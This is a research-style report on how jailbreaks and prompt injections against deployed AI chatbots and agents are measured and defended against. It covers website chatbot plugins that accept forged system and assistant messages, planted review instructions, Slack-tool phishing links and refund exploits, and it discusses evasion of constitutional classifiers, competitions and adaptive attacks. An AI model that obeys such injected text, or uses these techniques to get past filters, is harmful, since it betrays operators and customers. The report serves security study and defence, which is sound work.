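If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Judging errors add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would give the same 64% success rate for an assistant that never produced a harmful reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks based on many repeated samples benefit from such errors more than other attacks do.

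Real attempts are seldom independent, because some goals are much easier than others. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every goal has a 2% chance, or that attacks always succeed on one goal in 50 and never on the rest. In the second case, the share of goals achieved is still 2% after 50 attempts at each. Nakash and colleagues' airline tasks also varied in difficulty. The plain request succeeded in 42.5% of single runs. If the runs had been independent, four per task would have produced at least one success on 89% of tasks, but the actual figure was 60%.

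Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by letting each request have its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that succeed at least once is roughly

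1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small *α* means that many requests have almost no chance, so extra attempts help less. With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 19.6, the average chance per attempt is again 2%, but the exact version of the formula gives about 40% after 50 attempts, not 64%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by about two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

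Their model assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts, but a person who hears why the assistant refused can change the story, as Promptfoo did when it obtained the memo. Switching approaches can help even if the attacker learns little. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), role play, logical appeal and appeals to authority each worked on 17% to 24% of requests to a small model in the first round, but at least one of the three worked on 48%. However, an application can limit attempts or close an account, so 50 tries may be realistic against an anonymous chatbot but impossible for a logged-in bank customer.

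### A test that would measure transfer

A test of transfer has to change one thing at a time. It would use the same goals, prompts and judge on the bare model and on the application, with a plain request as a control in both places. That makes four success rates, such as these invented ones for role play:

| | Plain request | Role play | Added by role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
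| Application | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

Role play succeeds on this application 15% of the time and keeps about a quarter of its original effect. If plain requests had also succeeded 15% of the time, the application would be just as unsafe, but role play would have added nothing. Unit 42, for example, gives only role-play success rates for consumer products, without rates for plain requests.

Researchers have already carried out parts of this design. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same 264 harmful requests in plain and jailbroken form. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and role play and ready-made templates were among the most effective techniques. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they recognised the jailbreak wording. The benchmark covered single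 messages and no agents with tools, so its results fill only the top row of the table. Steel and colleagues' comparison of APIs with consumer apps covered only gradual escalation.

For refunds, the bare model has no policy to break and no money to pay out, so the fairest comparison would give it the shop's written policy and a simulated refund tool, but leave out the filters, order checks and payment limits. The application would run as a private copy with the same version of the model. Testers would restore its database after each run and count a success only when the records showed an improper payment. They could then add these protections one at a time to see which made the difference. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) similarly compares 100 system prompts by sending the same 2,622 attacks to one small model under each.

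Conversations are harder to match than single messages because the attacker's second message depends on the first reply. Testers can still give the same attacker the same instructions and number of turns on both systems. They would also need many more than the 20 goals in Nakash and colleagues' airline tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 140 separate goals for the plain request and another 140 for role play. Using the same goals for both could reduce that number.

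## Whether the application strengthens or weakens the model's defences

Most of the layers described so far add a safeguard between an attacker and the model, such as a filter, an order check or a limit on refunds. But an application can also weaken the model's own defences. The instruction hierarchy depends on accurate labels, and the software behind many small websites' chatbots gets them wrong.

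The main evidence comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), which studied 17 ready-made plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without programming. A plugin typically collects the site's text, adds a system prompt and passes visitors' questions to a commercial model. The study found traces of these plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Many of the sites belong to small businesses, but local governments, universities and international airports use the plugins too. The counts include some chatbots that don't work. In a random sample of 200 sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered questions.

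### A conversation that visitors can rewrite

A language model doesn't retain a conversation between messages, so each new question has to be sent with the earlier questions and replies. Each message carries a label: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the visitor's questions, "assistant" for the model's replies and "tool" for the output of other software. A well-designed application keeps this record on its own server. Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, instead had the visitor's browser send the record back with every question, without checking whether the visitor had changed it.

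A visitor who knew how to alter what the browser sends could therefore invent parts of the conversation. All eight plugins accepted forged messages under the assistant label, and seven also accepted them under the system label. None showed the forgeries in the dashboard where site owners review conversations.

An attacker who can forge a system message's label defeats the instruction hierarchy, because the forged message carries the same label as a real one. In one test by Guo and colleagues, extra training made the model better at resisting messages that imitated a system message, but those messages still carried their true, lower-ranked label.

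The developer's original instructions are still there, but they may not help much. Guo and colleagues gave their output monitor a version of the hierarchy in which the later of two conflicting instructions takes precedence if both have the same rank. A forged system message comes after the original, so a model that follows this rule correctly would obey the attacker.

Forged assistant messages probably work for a different reason, since the ranking covers system, developer, user and tool messages but not the model's own earlier replies. Meincke and colleagues found that models comply more often after they have granted an easier, related request, and an attacker can forge a reply that grants one.

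Kaya and colleagues tried to get chatbots to reveal their system prompts on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one attempt succeeded on 219 sites (73%).

The researchers didn't have the real prompts to check against, so they counted an answer as a leak if at least three of its sentences read like a developer's instructions. A model could have made up such sentences, but that probably didn't happen often, because 76% of the recovered prompts closely matched known templates, mostly ones the plugin's developer had published.

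The rise from 1% to about 55% overstates the label's effect, because the plain request only asked for the prompt, whereas the forged messages also contained a false premise to justify revealing it. Separating the two effects requires sending the same wording under different labels, which Kaya and colleagues later did on a simulated chatbot.

### Customer reviews that reach the model

The other fault concerns the chatbot's input. Fifteen of the plugins can collect a website's text automatically, so the owner doesn't have to re-enter every product detail. They take all the visible text on a page, including reviews and comments. When a customer asks about a product, the plugin finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input.

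Suppose a rival of the camping shop posts a tent review containing an instruction to recommend the rival's tents instead. The plugin stores the review along with the shop's own description, and the model receives both when a customer asks about the tent. This indirect prompt injection can affect every customer who asks about that tent until the review is removed. The shop may struggle to find the review, because 13 of the 15 plugins don't show owners which passages the chatbot retrieved.

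Retrieved text should carry the tool label, the lowest rank in the hierarchy, but only one of the 15 plugins used it. Seven added the text as system messages, which gives a stranger's review the same authority as the shop's own instructions. Four used assistant messages and three used user messages. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers inferred the label by questioning the chatbot, so a few of these could be wrong.

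Correct labels would solve only part of the problem. The shop's product description and the rival's review would both arrive as tool output, and the model could not reliably tell which one the shop had written. Even a perfect hierarchy cannot rank two sources differently if the application gives them the same label.

To see how many real shops had this problem, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 shops with working chatbots from the users of the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about specific complaints customers had posted, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

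The 13 shops were exposed to an attack, but the researchers posted nothing themselves and there is no evidence that anyone had attacked them. The true number of exposed shops may be higher, because the team asked each chatbot no more than five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. The sample is small, so the share of exposed shops among all those using the plugin could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

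In the simulation, the planted review contained instructions for the assistant to look up a competing brand of water bottle and show the results. Kaya and colleagues tested each way of inserting the review on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under a weak system prompt, the attack succeeded in about 40% of runs when the plugin added the review to the end of the system prompt, and in 13% when the review carried the tool label. A stricter prompt lowered these figures to about 35% and 6%.

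Some of the more capable models did worst when the review was in the system prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed it there in all ten runs, but in none when it had the tool label. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed it in nine of ten runs in the system prompt and in one with the tool label. Several smaller models never obeyed it in either position. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being better at following instructions in a system prompt. If they are right, upgrading to a better model could make a shop with a badly designed plugin easier to attack.

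### Three prompts and three labels

For direct attacks, Kaya and colleagues gave the simulated chatbot one of three system prompts. The weak prompt made it a sales agent without strict limits on unrelated tasks. The general prompt told it to stick to its role and its data. The most specific prompt added an explicit ban on certain activities, including programming. The weak and general prompts came from templates used for 36% and 33% of the prompts recovered from live sites.

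Two of the attacker's three aims were to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and to hijack it for an unrelated task, in this case writing a short program. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of such hijacking, in which a project turned Chipotle's support chatbot into a free engine for coding tools.

The attacker's third aim was to misuse the chatbot's tool for alerting staff on Slack when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make the chatbot post a link of the attacker's choosing to a channel that the whole company reads, which would be a good way to spread a phishing link.

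The researchers sent each attack ten times to each of the 11 models, under the user, assistant or system label. Only OpenAI's five models accept extra system messages, so the system rows cover 50 runs per prompt and the others 110:

| Aim | Label on the attack | Weak prompt | General limits | Programming forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | User | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| | Assistant | 41% | 38% | 42% |
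| | System | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Write a program | User | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| | Assistant | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| | System | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | User | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| | Assistant | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| | System | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The effect of a forged label is clearest in OpenAI's models, because they were tested with all three labels. Across the three prompts, ordinary user messages never got these models to write the program in 150 runs, while forged system messages succeeded 92 times. For the Slack tool, user messages succeeded twice and forged system messages 65 times. The models had almost always resisted the false premise when it came from a user, and the plugin's design error made the same premise work. A test on the bare model with ordinary user messages would have missed this weakness.

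The specific and general prompts both stopped all hijacking by ordinary user messages. Under the weak prompt, the paper's table shows 11 successes in 110 runs, or 10%, although the text gives the rate as about 20%. Ten of the 11 came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ordinary messages posed little risk of hijacking for most of these models even under the weak prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the other two prompts would help.

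The explicit ban made more difference against forged messages, cutting the success of forged assistant messages from 38% under the general prompt to 15%, and of forged system messages from 62% to 24%. But the ban named the task that the attacker then requested. A shop that forbids programming might not think to forbid homework, translation or legal advice, and the results don't show how well the prompt would block requests it doesn't mention.

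Tool misuse through ordinary user messages succeeded in about 37% of runs whichever prompt was in place, but the rate varied sharply between models. Claude Haiku 3.5 and the three Gemini models failed in every run under every prompt, so they showed no resistance to this particular attack, even with the two stricter prompts. The other seven models failed only four times in 210 runs. Because each model's results were so consistent, repeating the same message ten times added little information.

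### Why limiting the topic doesn't protect the tools

A model can fairly easily check whether a request breaks a rule against unrelated tasks. If a customer asks a chatbot that sells water bottles to write a program, the model can recognise that the request is unrelated without deciding whether the customer is honest or the story in the message is true.

Sending a Slack alert, however, is part of the chatbot's job. The attack changes when the chatbot sends the alert, where it goes and what it contains, and a rule about staying on topic doesn't restrict any of these. The camping shop would have the same problem with refunds. Even if its system prompt limited the assistant to tents, orders and returns, a request to send a refund to someone else's card would still be on topic.

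When the attacker used a forged label, tool misuse was more common under the stricter prompts. With the system label, it rose from 30% under the weak prompt to 60% under the most specific one. Kaya and colleagues don't explain this. A prompt that insists on obeying instructions may also make a model more likely to obey forged ones. But they tested only one attack wording on five models, so the increase could reflect how a few models reacted to particular phrases.

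Instructions about the tool itself worked better. Kaya and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions to include rules such as using only the channel and topics that the developer had set. The new instructions reduced attack success by 40% to 75%. If the same reduction applied to the 37% figure, attacks would still succeed roughly 9% to 22% of the time, which is too high for a tool that can pay refunds. Fixing the channel in the software would be safer, because no message could then change it.

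This matters more as chatbots gain tools. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them, 42 with tools built by the site's own developers. The names and descriptions of those tools suggested functions such as order lookups and password recovery. The researchers didn't test them, because doing so could have changed real records. But Heaton (2026) reports in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that a security researcher got some companies' support chatbots to send phishing emails from the companies' own addresses.

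### Fixes, and who made them

The best fix for forged history is to store the conversation on the server, where visitors can't edit it. If a plugin has to keep it in the browser, the server can attach a digital signature to each genuine message. The signature depends on the message's exact text and a secret key, so a visitor without the key can't produce a valid one for an invented message.

The server also has to check every signature. The train operator Eurostar's chatbot signed messages after they had passed a content filter, but the server checked only the latest message's signature (Willing, 2025, *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*). A tester from the security company Pen Test Partners could put a harmless message last and alter the earlier ones, which then reached the model unchecked. He used this to get the system prompt. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen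 Test Partners published its findings.

People disagree about how serious the Eurostar flaw was. An employee of Promptfoo, the red-teaming service, argues in *eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of the findings weren't real vulnerabilities. The chatbot had no tools or private data, so bypassing its filter only let visitors steer what it told them, and some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* also notes that a login protected information behind the site. This is a good argument that the flaw did little harm at the time, but the design is still a concern because the same flaw would become serious as soon as Eurostar let the chatbot change a booking.

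How a website handles the model's reply also matters. If the site displays the reply as web code, an injected instruction can make a browser run a malicious script. Researchers found this flaw in Lenovo's support chatbot, which the company has since patched, according to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). Drupal's security advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a chatbot module, which an attacker could exploit by placing malicious instructions in a site's content.

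The simplest fix for customer reviews is to keep them out of the chatbot's material, much as GOV.UK Chat answers only from official guidance. Kaya and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to find the parts of a page that visitors write. On ten shops it found the right parts with one false alarm, for about five cents a page. An owner who wants the chatbot to discuss reviews can give them the tool label and mark where they begin and end, although the markers helped OpenAI's models more than Google's.

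Nobody has shown that these fixes would withstand a determined attacker. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised this concern. It applies most to the rewritten tool instructions and the program that finds reviews, because both rely on a language model's judgement, and less to storing the history on the server, which doesn't depend on a model.

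Kaya and colleagues told the developers of all eight plugins about the forged-history problem in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation to its server and adopted stricter prompt templates that forbid programming, so the attack used on the 300 live sites should no longer work against that plugin. The second most popular plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts it, because some customers' set-ups depend on editing messages. The other six developers had either not replied or not fixed the problem when the paper came out.

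The one plugin that was fully fixed ran on more sites than the other seven combined, but those seven were still on about 5,700 sites in April 2025. The researchers also told the two biggest developers that their plugins could feed malicious reviews to the model, and neither had acted.

### What newer models change

None of the 11 models in the experiment is recent as of late 2026. The attacks were also simple. The researchers wrote five versions of each, chose the one that worked best in a few trials, and never adapted it to a model's replies. A more persistent attacker would probably do better. In a smaller test with planted reviews, blunt commands were sometimes about four times as effective as the wording used in the main experiment.

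Newer models don't reliably resist planted instructions. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that these instructions compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. The rate was lower for GPT-5.4 (12.6%) than for the older GPT-5 (26.3%), but lower still for the small GPT-5 Nano (8.4%). *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that an attack's success still depends heavily on its source. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.7% of attacks in prompts succeeded, compared with 27.8% of those hidden in "skills", files that most agent software treats as trusted instructions.

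The closest newer test to a shop's situation is Amazon's *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models 90 simulated tasks, about a third of them disputes between buyers and sellers in an online marketplace. In one, the order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence that includes a request for $1,074.99. The buyer might tell the agent to pay the larger sum or cite a false policy that adds repair costs. An agent that complies with either still does its assigned task with the right tool, but refunds the wrong amount.

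Without added defences, such attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs. False rules worked 21.2% of the time, compared with 15.0% for direct instructions. This fits evidence from customer-service tests that believable false premises work better than open attempts to override the rules.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences that could replace or supplement a topic limit:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
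|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Limits on tool calls | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| General ranking of sources in the system prompt | 12.8% | 99.6% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Naming the trusted sources in the system prompt | 8.9% | 99.3% |
| Tracking where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Limits on tool calls barely helped, for much the same reason that limiting the topic failed to protect the Slack tool. A dispute agent needs the refund tool, so the policy has to allow it, and the attacker only changes the amount. Tracking the source of every value stopped nearly all attacks, but it made the agent fail at most of its ordinary work.

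Naming the trusted sources in the system prompt cut attack success by almost half. The marketplace agent's prompt ranked platform policies and verified records above anything a buyer or seller claims. A system prompt can therefore give tools some protection if it specifies who may decide the amount, as well as which subjects the agent may discuss. But Zhang and colleagues warn that this result may be too favourable, because the prompt contained the same principles they had used to build the test cases.

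Such reminders may also help less as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that adding the hierarchy's rules to the prompt, or repeating the developer's instructions, helped GPT-5 Mini. After they trained the model further on the hierarchy, most such measures added little safety, caused a greater loss of ability and sometimes made the model less robust.

A website owner can't do that training either because, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, whoever trains the model has to build the instruction hierarchy into it. The plugin's developer can only keep the labels accurate. None of these newer studies tested the forged histories that Kaya and colleagues found, and better training wouldn't necessarily help against a forged label.

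Larger companies often use platforms such as Zendesk or Intercom instead of a small plugin. Kaya and colleagues left these platforms out because they assumed they were generally less prone to such faults, but they didn't test that assumption. Eurostar, a large company, made almost the same mistake with its chatbot's conversation history, although one case isn't enough to tell how common the mistake is.

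Published safety information also leaves unclear whether applications strengthen or weaken a model's defences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that enterprise platforms mostly describe safety in terms of legal compliance and data security, and report little testing of the agents themselves. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had configurable guardrails but no documented way to contain an agent that goes wrong. Customers who build assistants on these platforms therefore have to choose many of the protections themselves.

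## Whether filters and monitoring hold against attackers who adapt

A shop that has to choose its own protections will probably start with a filter. Several of the filters described so far did well against well-known jailbreaks, but a filter that stops 99% of a fixed set of prompts may do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds.

Developers often test their defences only against attacks that don't adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested layered filters that completely stopped an ordinary attack on the most harmful requests, and found that most attacks got through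 once they were aimed at the whole system. Both results are good reasons to distrust tests that only replay old prompts. They don't show that every filter is weak, and the best-documented commercial filter has held up much better.

### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

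The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category the rules cover. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks. It trains two classifiers on all of these examples and on a pool of harmless text, which helps prevent false alarms.

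The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, its score at token *t* is

(1 − *ω*) × *p*ₜ + *ω* × max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the estimate at that token and *ω* rises gradually from 0 to 1. Early in training, each estimate counts separately, which keeps the learning stable. By the end, only the highest estimate so far counts, because in real use a single high estimate is enough to stop the reply.

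An attacker might ask the model to answer in a private code that the output classifier can't read, so the team trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code.

### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten weapons-related questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The attackers knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

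None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. The attackers tried DAN prompts, role play and gradual escalation, among other methods. In the best reports, they mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think these methods exploited the scoring more than they defeated the filters.

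However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for anyone to deploy it. The team then built a more practical version to block information on chemical weapons and tested it automatically. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to distinguish from chance. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human testing that people usually quote alongside these figures were done on the prototype, and the prompts in the automated test didn't change in response to refusals.

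Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included role play, codes and prompt injection, so role play can still help a skilled attacker against a strong filter.

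Participants in the demonstration found one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats. An attacker can reuse or share such a jailbreak, so the effort needed to find it is more informative than the success rate. Finding it was probably easier in the demonstration than it would be in real life, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

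### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

Further testing showed that attackers could evade the original design by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent on its own. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) introduced an "exchange" classifier, which checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

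This took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone.

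Paid attackers tested each design on eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The fourth column below shows how many such attacks one would expect if the design were no better than the original:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Expected at the original rate | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
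|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first stage added | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final design with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design clearly saves compute, but its improvement in robustness is less certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the design adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. If it were no better than the original, there would still be about a 12% chance of attackers finding at most one high-risk attack. Attackers found eight high-risk attacks across the three newer designs, compared with about 19 expected if those designs were no better than the original. This is stronger evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. But the designs protected different models, and the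 team changed the questions and rewards partway through testing.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new architecture explains only part of that drop, because the original design refused just 0.073% of traffic in the newer comparison.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. But bounty hunters aren't the strongest attackers, and experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute first stage, using considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

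These filters wouldn't protect the camping shop's refunds, because they look for information about weapons. The shop could use a classifier trained on its own rules, but that classifier couldn't check whether a customer's story was true.

### A public competition against 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that came closer to the problem a shop faces. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it, with the UK's AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Each agent had a policy and simulated tools, and the attacker had a forbidden goal, such as obtaining another patient's medical records.

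Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in roughly 3.4% of attempts. The organisers also give success rates by session, which are higher:

| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
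| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Attackers got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to elicit from it. Common strategies included manipulating the context with text posing as new developer instructions, text imitating the model's own reasoning, or false signs that a new session had begun.

The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred best. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, which is broadly consistent with Angell and colleagues' work on similarity. Some attacks needed only small changes to work for a different goal. One template succeeded on 45% to 58% of the target behaviours on three Gemini models.

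The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. A single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, and ten attempts produced violations for nearly all of them on most models. Less skilled people can therefore reuse an adaptive attacker's prompt unchanged until someone patches the weakness.

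Stronger models resisted somewhat better on average, but the relationship was weak. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. These models are now old. The average participant also made about 900 attempts, which would give a real operator many chances to notice the attack.

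### Fixed and adaptive attacks on newer models

More recent models resist fixed prompts very well. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later on Fable 5.1. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

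The fixed attacks disguised requests in six standard ways, including encodings and a DAN-style role play. For the persuasion attack, another model rewrote each request once, using techniques such as appeals to authority and role play. The adaptive attacks revised a prompt based on the target's replies, either in a loop or through a tree search, which tries several versions and drops the weakest.

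| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Revision in a loop | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The results for revision in a loop cover only some of the harm categories. The table also exaggerates the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, because Franco counted every disguise as a separate attempt but counted a whole tree search as one. Tree search looks 50 times as effective as the disguises on Opus 4.8. If each of the 80 successful disguises had worked on a different request, they would have succeeded on 1.0% of requests, and the gap would still be large, at about eight to one.

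Much of tree search's advantage seems to come from having a model write a new prompt for each request, as with Unit 42's role-play scenes. Learning from refusals explains only part of the advantage, since about half of tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step, before the attacker had much chance to learn.

Another reason for Fable 5's low rates is that it often didn't reply. It gave no reply to 44% of the attempts in the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models. When it did reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time, about the same as on Opus 4.8, but persuasion succeeded much less often than on Opus 4.8.

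Fable 5.1 was far more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, so exactly how much more vulnerable it is remains uncertain. The tests also left out system prompts, output filters and monitoring. These defenses would probably lower the success rates.

### How test findings became fixes

Government testers have examined some of these missing layers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The US center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An intruder who combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent could take control of the computers it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

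The British team looked for universal jailbreaks that would get help with biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025. Some reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to correct product settings that let harmful content avoid moderation. Better classifier training would not have fixed those settings. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem in their own tests, when a coding error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply.

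Anthropic gave the same two institutes access to its classifiers. It acknowledges in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that an attacker could bypass an early version by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. A false premise can therefore mislead the filter as well as the model. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

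Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from describing their products as well tested. But the institute's testing also suggests progress. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, though they still found weaknesses in every system (UKTN, 2025). Md Raz, a researcher at New York University, said in CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 suggest that this trend has exceptions.

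### What only an operator can do

OpenAI switched off account bans for the British testers so that they could keep working. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. Testing a model through an API usually can't measure how much account bans protect it.

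Bans make experimenting more expensive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and gets the account banned with probability *b*. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs an average of (*p* + *b*)/*p* accounts for each success. With a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of a ban, the average is 21 accounts. If each account costs £20 in money and effort to set up, the attacker spends an average of £420 to get the £400 refund. Without bans, the attacker would need only one account and an average of about 100 messages.

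The calculation assumes that the operator notices failed attempts, which is hard when they look like ordinary complaints. If the operator detects and bans only 1% of them, the attacker needs two accounts. After a ban, the attacker can still use what they learned. Banning an account after one false alarm would also punish an honest customer, so an operator could require several flags before closing an account.

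Rate limits mainly slow attackers down. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration averaged nearly 900 chats each. With a limit of 20 chats a day, that would take about six weeks, during which staff could review the logs and change the defence. Limits do little against someone who already has a working prompt, so the operator also needs to patch quickly. For example, a trick that wins five £400 refunds a day would cost a shop £2,000 if the fix took one day and £60,000 if it took 30.

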